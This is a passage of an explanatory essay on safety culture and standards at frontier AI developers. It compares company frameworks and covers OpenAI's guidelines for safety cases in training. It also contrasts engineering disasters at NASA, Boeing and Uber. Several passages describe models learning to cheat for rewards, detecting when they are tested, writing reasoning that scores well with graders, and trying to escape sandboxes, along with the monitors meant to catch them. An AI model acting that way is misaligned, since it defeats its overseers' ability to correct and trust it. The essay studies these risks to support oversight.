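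But a company that adopts shared practices still has to decide which risks come first. If it receives a thousand internal reports, it has to choose which ones to investigate first. Containment costs money and slows research, and how much a company should do depends on what it fears will get out. An engineer with authority to stop a launch needs to know what would justify stopping it. If a model sometimes hides its reasoning but passes every other test, Group A would hold it back and Group B would probably ship it.

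Employees who fear different risks sometimes have no common ground on a decision. In the November disputes, an employee who feared misuse could support keeping the strongest models internal, one who feared loss of control could oppose training them, and one who feared concentrated power could see a secret, very capable model as the worst outcome. A reporting system or stop button would not have resolved their disagreement.

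Manheim's premise is therefore partly right but too strong as stated. Staff can share many safety habits while they disagree about the risks, and a company can start building these habits before its staff reach a consensus, which the surveys suggest is far away. But the company does need a ranking of the risks that it will act on when money or a launch is at stake. For example, a board could reserve part of the budget for each risk and decide in advance which test results would halt a release. Employees who would have chosen differently could still follow such a rule if they knew who had set it and what evidence would change it.

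## The lack of standard safety practices

A standard practice is a written safety procedure that companies use across an industry and open to outside checking. Frontier developers publish policies and examine their models at length, but each company mostly does so in its own way. They have few tests that give much the same result whoever runs them. A board needs such a test if it is to decide in advance which results would halt a release.

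### Five parts of a standard practice

An outsider can tell whether a company followed a procedure only if it has five parts:

- a trigger, which fixes when the work must happen
- the procedure itself
- a pass mark, which separates an acceptable result from an unacceptable one
- a person or body with authority to stop the work
- a record that an outsider can inspect

The routine inspection of light aircraft at American flying schools has all five. Federal rules require an inspection after every 100 hours of flight for aircraft that schools use for paid lessons. A licensed mechanic follows a checklist, which must include the items that the FAA, the aviation regulator, lists, such as the engine, the controls and the brakes. The manufacturer's manual sets limits, including how thin a brake lining may become. If a part falls outside its limits, the mechanic refuses to approve the aircraft, and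 the school cannot use it for lessons until someone fixes the fault. The mechanic enters the date, the aircraft's total hours and the result in the maintenance record, with a signature and licence number. The school must show this record to the FAA on request.

The school's owner may be impatient and may employ the mechanic. But the owner didn't choose the 100 hours or the brake limit, and the mechanic could lose a licence for signing a false record. An inspector who doubts the record can measure the brake lining.

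If a safety standard is vague about when a model must be tested, a team can avoid testing by calling its new model a minor update. The standard also needs a pass mark, because without one managers can accept any result.

### What developers' frameworks contain

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of 12 companies as they stood in December 2025. METR, which had proposed such policies in 2023, looked for nine elements. All 12 frameworks described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way to update the policy. Eleven covered protecting model weights from theft. Nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and nine specified when or how often to test. Only eight gave conditions for halting development.

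The rarest element, found in seven frameworks, was a commitment to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing. A tester who asks a question once, in plain words, may miss an ability that a determined user could reach with better prompts, extra tools or further training, and so pass a model that should have failed.

METR counted companies' promises, but two companies can mean different things by the same promise. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological weapons if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. A model that helps novices no more than a rival's already released model could cross OpenAI's threshold, because neither model existed in 2021, and stay below Meta's, because its help is not unique. Anthropic and Google DeepMind used wording that differed from both.

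The table compares five companies on the five parts. OpenAI's row is based on its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a description of its procedures from November. The other rows rely mainly on the texts METR compared and on *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), which covers who approves decisions. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, so its row includes some later practices.

| Company | Trigger | Procedure | Pass mark | Who can stop the work | Record for outsiders |
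|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Each move from research to internal use to release | Tests of the model and its safeguards | Company judges that safeguards are sufficient | Management; a board committee can delay a release | Framework and summaries of results |
| Anthropic | Company's own timetable | Tests and written risk reports | Company judges that safeguards match capabilities | Management; serious cases go to the board and an independent trust | Risk reports; outside evaluators working inside the company |
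| Google DeepMind | Company's own timetable | Tests for "critical capability levels" | Internal councils approve a response to any level reached | Management and the councils | Framework and summaries of results |
| Meta | Company's own timetable | Checks against scenarios of attack | Model does not uniquely enable a catastrophe, or safeguards lower the risk | Management | Framework and summaries of results |
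| xAI | No timetable that METR could find | Mainly benchmark tests | Numerical scores | Management | Framework and summaries of results |

In every row of the table, the power to stop the work stays inside the company. OpenAI's board committee is one of the stronger arrangements because it can delay a release until its safety concerns are resolved, according to an update on the company's voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). In its November description, the company wrote only that its internal advisory group "may" review decisions.

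xAI's pass marks were the easiest to check, but a checkable number can still be a poor standard. Its framework of August 2025 accepted a model for release if the model was dishonest in fewer than half of the trials on a benchmark called MASK.

The law has begun to require safety frameworks, but it lets companies decide how strict those frameworks are. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European code of practice commit to defining measurable levels of risk. Under both, a regulator can check whether a company kept the commitments it set for itself.

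This gives companies a reason to commit to less in their legal frameworks than in their internal ones. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and European law in May, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its internal work, some of which goes beyond legal requirements. Anthropic also wrote a second framework for California. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes this to show that a company can give one document to the authorities and keep another "for real". A kinder explanation is that lawyers do not want every internal ambition to become a legal duty. Either way, the public can hold the company only to the weaker document.

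### The Future of Life Institute's grades

Without a common standard, outsiders have tried to grade companies on safety. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, published its latest AI Safety Index in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mainly on public documents, research and press reports, but also used a survey that five of the companies completed.

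Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral all received failing grades. The industry did worst on existential safety. Reviewers gave companies credit for studying how their models work internally and monitoring the models' reasoning, but thought these methods could not contain a sufficiently capable system.

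The grades depend on the judgement of a panel whose prominent members, such as the computer scientist Stuart Russell, are already very worried about advanced AI. They also depend on what companies disclose, since a company that keeps good practices secret would look much like one that has none. All three companies with failing grades had not answered the survey.

The panel's other main finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, which it called "moving the goalposts". This finding depends less on opinion, because anyone can check it by comparing two versions of a policy. In December 2025, METR counted all four companies among those with conditions for halting development, so METR's count may already be out of date.

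Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model and can build in the controls they need. It also considers it a risk for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone. The objection is fair for indicators about safeguards around a company's own app, and outsiders can test an open model without asking permission. But a developer cannot recall published weights, so testing for dangerous capabilities before release is more important for Mistral than for rivals that keep their weights private.

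### What existing standards cover

Other industries have standards for managing risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026), a paper by 29 researchers, examines how well these standards fit frontier AI. It covers the usual stages of risk management (planning, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks) and sorts the problems it finds by cause. Some arise because scientists disagree about what works, some because AI companies' habits conflict with established risk management, and the rest because companies carry out an agreed practice badly. More research would help where scientists disagree, but it will do little where companies neglect methods they already accept.

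Standard safety practices are difficult to apply to general-purpose AI models from the planning stage, when safety standards require engineers to specify a product's intended use. An infusion pump has a clear intended use, but a general-purpose model can summarise a contract, tutor a child or look for vulnerabilities in a bank's software, and its developer cannot list everything that customers will try. Planners in other fields also set goals such as "no single failure shall cause loss of life", which are hard to apply to a system with no fixed use.

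Ziosi and colleagues also noted that standards define risk differently. ISO 31000, a general standard for any organisation, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the likelihood and severity of harm to people. Under the ISO 31000 definition, a company can deal with a risk by insuring itself, which does nothing for the person who gets hurt. The researchers therefore preferred the safety guide. They proposed no solutions, and they warned that a stage with few listed problems may just be poorly understood so far.

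AI companies cite ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, more often than any other standard. It requires an organisation to manage its AI work by having a policy, assigning responsibilities, assessing risks and effects on people, auditing itself, and correcting the problems it finds. An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does these things, which provides a record and an external check that most company frameworks lack.

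ISO/IEC 42001 does not list the dangerous capabilities a developer should test for, explain how to test for them, or set a test result that would bar a model from release. Ziosi and colleagues class it among standards that mainly address narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Two certified developers could release models with very different levels of risk. The Frontier Governance Framework describes OpenAI's approach as "informed by" this standard, but OpenAI sets its own thresholds.

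### Why common standards are missing

International standards usually take about three years to write. When ISO/IEC 42001 appeared, OpenAI's leading model was GPT-4. Less than three years later, the company was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards. A committee that started writing a test for GPT-4 when ISO/IEC 42001 appeared would have finished it around the time of GPT-6.1 Astra.

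Accident statistics are also scarce. Aviation engineers can set an inspection interval by watching how thousands of similar parts wear out. AI developers have no comparable record of disasters, and a short record without failures is weak evidence of safety. If no failure occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n*. A hundred model releases without a catastrophe would therefore rule out only a risk above about 3 per cent per release, assuming the releases were alike.

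Researchers also do not agree on which tests measure what they are meant to measure. Unlike a brake lining, which has the same thickness whether or not anyone measures it, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki expects that models will get better at detecting tests and that the main current methods of checking their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) will become less reliable.

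Secrecy makes these problems harder to fix. AI developers treat their training methods, data and many internal results as trade secrets, whereas an aircraft manufacturer loses nothing by publishing a brake limit. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to what employees have. Mowshowitz welcomes the evaluators' arrival but thinks the promise has not fully held, because the companies have intellectual property to protect. A test cannot become a standard if developers will not let outsiders see how it works. Governments can do little about how fast AI develops or the shortage of accident data, but they could require companies to show their methods to a body that keeps them confidential, as nuclear operators do with INPO.

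### OpenAI's guidelines for training

The most detailed recent attempt at a standard practice is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the origins of safety cases to safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release.

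In a safety case, unlike a list of test scores, the developer has to connect the evidence to a claim. Suppose the claim is that a model cannot reach the internet during training. The developer might argue that the network has no outside connection, that expert attackers failed to find a way out, and that a monitor would stop any attempt to use a route they missed. A reviewer can then challenge each step. For example, the reviewer could object that the attackers had only two days, or that the monitor depends on the same network as the model.

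OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model may learn to cheat for rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each more capable generation of models brings new behaviour.

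Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should clean their training tasks, both by hand and with AI agents, and penalise models that exploit flaws in those tasks. The automated graders that assign rewards should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, the model could learn to write reasoning that scores well, and people would lose one of their best ways to notice bad intentions.

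Developers should also assume that some bad behaviour will survive training. They should keep the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and use partly trained copies of the model to search for ways out of it. A live monitor should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert a person on call and pause the run before harm occurs. Staff should store transcripts of what agents do in files that nobody can alter. They should measure how often the model recognises that it is in a test, and set a level at which development must stop.

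The rules on authority are stricter than those in most company frameworks. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, explains that several senior people should review the safety case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that any one of them should be able to veto the training run. Managers of a run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take this into account. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. Staff should also be able to trace where else the company has used a misaligned model, for example to grade other models or generate their training data.

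Kroll and colleagues listed safety review without the power to veto among the industry's hazards. OpenAI's guidelines address this with a trigger for review, a detailed procedure and clear authority to stop work. The records are hard to tamper with, but outsiders have no right to inspect them. The threshold for passing is the weakest part, because OpenAI recommends setting levels at which work should stop but gives no common numbers. Two companies could therefore follow the guidelines and stop at very different points. The guidelines also don't cover how the company or the public uses a model after training.

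By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases, cut frontier training off from the live internet and begun to monitor all internal use of models with tools. It also said it was having teams of its strongest models try continuously to escape. These are OpenAI's own claims, but they are specific enough for an outside assessor to check.

### Proposals for shared thresholds

A company that adopts such rules alone may fall behind competitors that do not. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* called for frontier developers to agree on shared safety principles. OpenAI's *AI policy window* later asked governments to set shared "safety bars" for when development should slow or stop. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more specific proposal in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*.

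Altman and Brockman proposed two principles, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) summarises. The first is that common standards should limit how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, though developers could raise the limits as safety methods improve. The second is that a company should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time its models are about to cross an agreed threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that even a system that shares its makers' aims could escape human control if people could no longer understand what it was doing. For the first threshold, they wanted the requirements to focus on how well people can monitor a model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

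They would measure capability partly by perplexity, as Pachocki had suggested a week earlier. He reported a log-perplexity of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. He expects further new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of *L* means that the model gives the correct next piece of text a probability whose geometric mean is e^(−*L*). That is about 40 per cent for GPT-4, 47 per cent for the later model, and 50 per cent at a score of 0.69. Small changes in the score can therefore accompany large changes in what a model can do.

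Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models over time. OpenAI's figures come from tests on its own internal code, which outsiders cannot see. Even on the same text, the score depends on how a company divides the text into pieces. Suppose two models' negative log-probabilities for a passage both add up to 760. If the first model's software divides the passage into 1,000 pieces and the second's into 1,250, their scores per piece are 0.76 and 0.61, although they predict the passage equally well. Developers could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on which text to use.

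Pachocki acknowledged the problem of comparison and three other weaknesses. Perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and close to that floor a tiny improvement might mean a large gain in ability. Most seriously for a safety limit, teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases what it can do without lowering its perplexity. A developer could stop just short of the limit and keep making its model more capable in other ways, which is why OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations. A METR employee quoted by thezvi still thinks perplexity is a better guide than computing power alone, because much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently.

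Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had published his own proposals a few hours before OpenAI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

- Developers would assess the risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
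- Government bodies or approved third parties would test and audit models, and authorities could block training, internal use or release.
- Independent evaluators would have access similar to that of employees.
- A much more capable model could not help to improve its successor for about 60 to 90 days, and authorities could extend the wait.
- Authorities could also stop the training or release of any model that did not meet the safety standards for its level of capability.

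Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor. The wait would give people time to study a model before it speeds up the next round of research. Anthropic has begun to test a 14-day wait, less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants in law. During those 14 days, the company may still use a model for safety and security work if it judges the model safe enough. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve security and alignment.

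The two companies' proposals complement each other. OpenAI suggests a measure but leaves open who would enforce a limit and what part governments would play. Amodei wants authorities with power to stop a model, but someone still has to write the standards they would apply. An earlier dispute shows how hard this will be. In October a leaked draft of a bill from Anthropic would have let authorities block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic agreed to revise the draft after safety campaigners complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

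Amodei also believes good practices can spread without a law. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz likes the idea but suspects some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Competition for recruits favours practices they can see from outside, such as a published policy, over dull ones, such as keeping records that can't be altered.

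### Whether early standards would freeze poor methods

Critics of early standards fear that a law written now would lock in today's tests, and that companies would work to pass them even after researchers had found better ones. OpenAI's own framework gives this argument some support. The forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* reports that the first draft called for dangerous-capability tests at least once for every doubling of effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods). That trigger was reasonable in 2023, when much of the progress came from larger training runs. But models that reason step by step later improved in ways that the size of a training run is a poor measure of. A law that locked in the 2023 trigger might have missed some of the most important changes.

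The five parts of a practice go out of date at different rates. It will still make sense to require that someone review a model before employees use it, that a named person can stop the work, and that nobody can alter the records, even when models are ten times as capable. Tests and pass marks go out of date much faster. Legislators could therefore put the lasting parts into law and let a technical body revise the others every few months.

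Researchers cannot discover which tests predict real incidents unless companies keep comparable results, and companies have little reason to do this until someone requires it. Waiting to set any standards would therefore delay the evidence needed to set standards for tests. An early standard for record-keeping would help produce that evidence.

Flexible standards can also become weak. All 12 frameworks METR examined allowed for updates, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that four leading companies had used changes to loosen their commitments. A technical body could reduce this danger if companies could not change its pass marks and it had to publish its reasons for every change. The risk of locking in poor methods is therefore a good argument against writing a particular test score into law, but a weak argument against having standards at all.

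### Whether practices or culture must come first

Manheim's first premise implies that safety practices need a safety culture. But the culture also needs the practices, because people partly learn what to care about from their daily work. A company with neither therefore seems to have no way to start building either one.

Engineers have used hazard analysis, the systematic search for ways a system could cause harm, since the 1940s, but *From Silos to Systems* describes the AI community as slow to adopt it. The paper applies one hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to three AI systems: a Dutch tool that warns doctors of infection in premature babies, a Canadian program that adjusts insulin doses, and image generators that artists use to plan videos.

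The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid, then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back to them. The analyst uses the diagram to work out which actions could be unsafe, and then what could lead to them. For example, it would be unsafe for an insulin program to give a dose while the patient's blood sugar is already falling. This could happen because a sensor reports late, the algorithm misreads the trend, or the patient has not understood an alarm.

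The researchers found that the method works for AI with some changes. It was designed for systems such as aircraft, where everyone agrees that a crash is a loss, but people disagree about what counts as harm from an image generator. The analysis helped find hazards that build up from several small problems and linked each harm to someone who could reduce it. An engineer who takes part may see for the first time who depends on her work, which is one way a safety practice could change what people pay attention to.

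The study cannot show that it does. The researchers carried out the analyses themselves and chose projects whose teams would work closely with them. For the insulin program, one researcher met the developers every month for eight months, which is more time than most product teams would give up before a launch. Teams that already valued safety were probably more willing to take part. One consultant described the opposite case, a hazard analysis done mainly to placate newer staff.

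A company can start building a safety culture with practices that need little goodwill from staff. An automatic pause works even if it annoys the engineer on call, and a file that nobody can alter stays intact even if a manager would prefer to change it. Staff who see an alert stop a run have a reason to take the next one seriously. Hazard analyses and safety cases need more goodwill, because a team in a hurry can leave out an awkward scenario and still produce a convincing document. They will work only where engineers are willing to look for reasons to delay their own project and reviewers know enough to notice what is missing.

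## Why technical organisations are slow to change

Manheim thought that established cultures resist change and that AI developers had inherited theirs from academia and start-ups. Four mechanisms help explain the resistance.

One reason technical organisations are slow to change is the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept breaking a rule when doing so has not yet caused harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term in her study of the Challenger disaster.

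Production pressure is the pressure from deadlines, budgets and competition to spend less time on safety. Kroll and colleagues point out that when a project runs late, managers often make up the time by cutting safety margins. They trace part of the Chernobyl accident to this habit. The test there was delayed by many hours so that the reactor could keep supplying power to factories that had quotas to meet, and a night shift that did not recognise the danger had to run it.

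Safety staff tend to have low standing among engineers, who admire people who build things more than people who check them. Staff with low standing are left out of meetings, hear about problems late and often depend for their budget on the projects they check.

Finally, rapid hiring can dilute a company's founding values. Suppose that 90 of a company's first 100 employees would delay a launch over a safety doubt, but only 60 per cent of later recruits would. After the company doubles in size five times, it has 3,200 employees, and only about 61 per cent of them would delay the launch, even though none of the original employees has changed their mind. The original employees can try to teach the later recruits, but there are now 31 recruits for each of them.

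### Challenger

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. The joint's designers had assumed that the gas would never damage the rings. But after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one of them. They calculated that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, and noted that there was a second ring behind the first. When damage on later flights fell within the range they had calculated, it seemed to confirm their analysis. In 1985 NASA formally restricted launches because of the joint, then waived the restriction for every flight.

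In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that NASA's managers had largely followed the agency's own rules. Each decision to accept a little more damage was documented, and was reasonable given the one before it. Because the standard moved slowly, the people watching it did not see how far it had moved. Many people had concluded that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule, which would have been easier to correct.

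Freezing weather was forecast for the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C). NASA's managers challenged the advice. Thiokol's managers left the conference call to talk among themselves, and one of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers then rejoined the call and approved the launch.

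The engineers who opposed launching Challenger had a stronger case than the one they made. Their charts left out the flights with undamaged O-rings, so the damage seemed to have little to do with temperature. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the missing flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 300 chance that all four cold launches were among the seven with damage. A better chart might have stopped the launch without any change in NASA's culture.

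### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam came off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* and hit its left wing. Hot gas got into the wing as the shuttle re-entered the atmosphere sixteen days later, and another seven astronauts died.

NASA's original requirements did not allow the shuttle's external tank to shed debris that could hit the shuttle. Yet foam had come off on more than 80 per cent of the missions for which NASA had usable images, and staff had come to treat the dents as something to repair between flights. While *Columbia* was in orbit, engineers made three requests for pictures of the wing. Managers did not pursue the requests, partly because they had already decided that foam could not bring down a shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture as much as the foam, and wrote a chapter comparing the *Columbia* and *Challenger* accidents.

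| | Challenger (1986) | Columbia (2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Departure that became normal | Hot gas damaged the O-rings | Foam hit the shuttle |
| Production pressure | Plan to reach 24 flights a year by 1990 | Space station deadline of February 2004, with a countdown on managers' screensavers |
| Safety staff | Nobody invited them to the call before the launch | They attended mission meetings but said little |
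| Burden of proof | Engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe | Engineers had to show that the wing was damaged before they could get pictures of it |

The Rogers Commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony. Afterwards NASA redesigned the joint, lowered its flight targets and set up a safety office at headquarters. But the shuttle programme still paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it, and the headquarters office had little direct power over it.

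The 87 flights without a loss that followed these reforms were weak evidence that they had worked. The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about one in 68. If the risk had been one in 68 both before and after 1986, the chance of 87 flights without a loss would still have been about 27 per cent. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission, reported that NASA's managers had put the risk at about 1 in 100,000 before the Challenger accident, while many of the working engineers had put it nearer to 1 in 100.

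NASA is unusually good evidence that culture can survive a reorganisation, because much the same pattern returned there after seventeen years. The two inquiries are not fully independent, because Vaughan advised the *Columbia* board and helped to write the chapter that compares the accidents. The board was therefore likely to find what she had found before. Two accidents also cannot show how often normalised deviance leads to harm. When *Columbia* launched, NASA had waived its requirements for 3,233 critical items, and nearly all of those decisions proved harmless. Accepting small departures from the rules is a hard habit for engineers to break because it usually does no harm.

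### Boeing

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had not mentioned MCAS in the pilots' manual.

Boeing had launched the MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus, and wanted airlines to be able to switch to it without training their pilots in a simulator. It promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required simulator training. This gave Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Kroll and colleagues describe how business pressure led the company to suppress safety work on the system. Boeing argued to regulators that a similar system had performed well on a military tanker, but the tanker's version compared two sensors and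 the MAX's relied on one.

A US House of Representatives committee (2020) found that managers of Boeing's MAX programme kept a countdown clock in a conference room. The committee also obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of its engineers who checked designs on behalf of the FAA, in which 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure. These engineers had legal authority, but they depended on Boeing for their pay and promotion.

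Former employees often trace Boeing's problems to its 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, after which finance gained influence and engineering lost it. Harry Stonecipher, who came from McDonnell Douglas and later ran Boeing, said in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture so that the company was run like a business rather than a great engineering firm. Whether that change caused the crashes is open to interpretation. But if he succeeded, leaders can change a technical culture within a few years, at least when investors favour the change.

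After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing set up a board safety committee, a safety management system and new channels for reporting concerns. Congress ordered an expert panel to review the results. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, held over 250 interviews and reported in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. Safety procedures kept changing, which confused staff, and some doubted that they could report a problem without retaliation. Boeing had made retaliation harder by reorganising the unit that checks designs for the FAA, but managers could still influence the pay of the unit's staff.

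In January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, the cover over an unused door opening blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Factory workers had removed it for a repair, left no record, and put it back without its four bolts. In June 2025 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, blamed Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory staff. Only one member of the 24-person door team had ever opened such a cover, and he was on holiday at the time. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3.1 million for violations around the time of the blowout. Among other things, it found that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the checking unit to approve an aircraft that did not meet standards, so that the company could deliver it on schedule.

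Boeing shows how much can stay the same after two disasters, a change of chief executive and close attention from Congress. How much improved is harder to tell, because nobody ran the expert panel's interviews before the crashes, so there is no baseline, and inspectors who look harder will find more violations. The door panel failure also came from factory work and the MCAS failure from design, so a shared culture is a plausible but unproven cause of both.

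### Uber's self-driving unit

Uber's self-driving unit changed much faster. On 18 March 2018, one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, which it needed to predict her path. It had no category for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. When it detected the emergency, it waited a second before acting, because Uber wanted to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking to stop the two systems interfering with each other.

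All of this left the test driver as the last defence, which Uber had also weakened. In late 2017 it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Managers seldom watched the recordings that would have shown drivers looking at their phones. *The Information* reported that Robbie Miller, an operations manager, emailed executives five days before the crash to warn that the cars were in too many minor accidents. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide and did not charge Uber. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure.

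Uber had acted on many of the failings by the time the NTSB published its criticism of the company's safety culture in November 2019. It stopped testing on public roads for about nine months and resumed on a small scale with two trained people in each car. It let the manufacturer's emergency braking work alongside its own software, removed the one-second delay, monitored drivers for inattention, and gave staff an anonymous way to report concerns. It also began building a safety management system and published a framework for safety cases.

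Several things made this easier than reform at NASA or Boeing. The unit was only about three years old, so its habits were less entrenched. It could stop testing without cancelling flights or failing to deliver orders, and Arizona's governor had suspended its permission to test there anyway. Nobody could treat the death as an acceptable departure from normal, either.

But outsiders could see changes only to equipment and procedures, the surface level in Schein's account of culture. Uber sold the unit in December 2020, after relatively little further driving on public roads. The unit never had to keep its new habits through years without a serious accident, or while a rival was about to launch. The case shows that a young technical organisation can reorganise within months of a death, but it doesn't show that the unit's deeper assumptions changed.

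### Habits from academia and start-ups

Universities reward researchers for being first with a new result. A method only has to work well enough to publish, and a score on a shared benchmark is a convenient way to show that it does. This research rarely has users who could get hurt, so researchers don't have to ask who will maintain the system or what happens when it fails. Kroll and colleagues add that many people assumed machine learning was an entirely new kind of software, and so gave up the older practice of writing down what a system must do before building it.

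Start-ups added a habit of releasing products early and fixing them later. Facebook's motto was "move fast and break things" until 2014, when Zuckerberg replaced it with a promise to move fast with stable infrastructure. By then a large business depended on the site, and fixing mistakes was taking more time than speed had saved. Releasing early is sensible for a photo-sharing app, whose makers can fix a fault the same afternoon. It suits AI less well when a model's weights are public or other companies have built the model into their products.

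*Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* reports interviews with eight practitioners, which suggest how organisational habits affect safety work. Teams outside regulated industries often skipped hazard analysis because it took too long. One company liked a new method but found it too complicated for its timetable. A team left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Some organisations discouraged staff from looking for hazards because a company is easier to blame for a danger it has written down. One interviewee described the opposite incentive, at a company that paid employees a bonus if a failure they had predicted in writing happened. The researchers approached 37 people but interviewed only eight, and only some of those eight worked on AI products, so the interviews show that such attitudes exist but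 not how common they are.

AI developers have inherited some useful habits from academia and start-ups. Academics are used to criticising one another's results in public, which is close to the questioning attitude that nuclear regulators try to teach. Start-ups are used to changing how they work every few months. A company could apply both habits to safety if safety work earned as much prestige as work on new models.

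OpenAI tried something like this in July 2023, when it founded a team to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. A second team, which advised on readiness for more advanced AI, closed that October when its head, Miles Brundage, left. These events fit the pattern of production pressure and low standing, but they are two years old, and OpenAI has since adopted stricter rules for training and paused training runs after incidents. In 2026 it also dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who write in *OpenAI cannot make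 AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

### Anthropic's growth and stock-market listing

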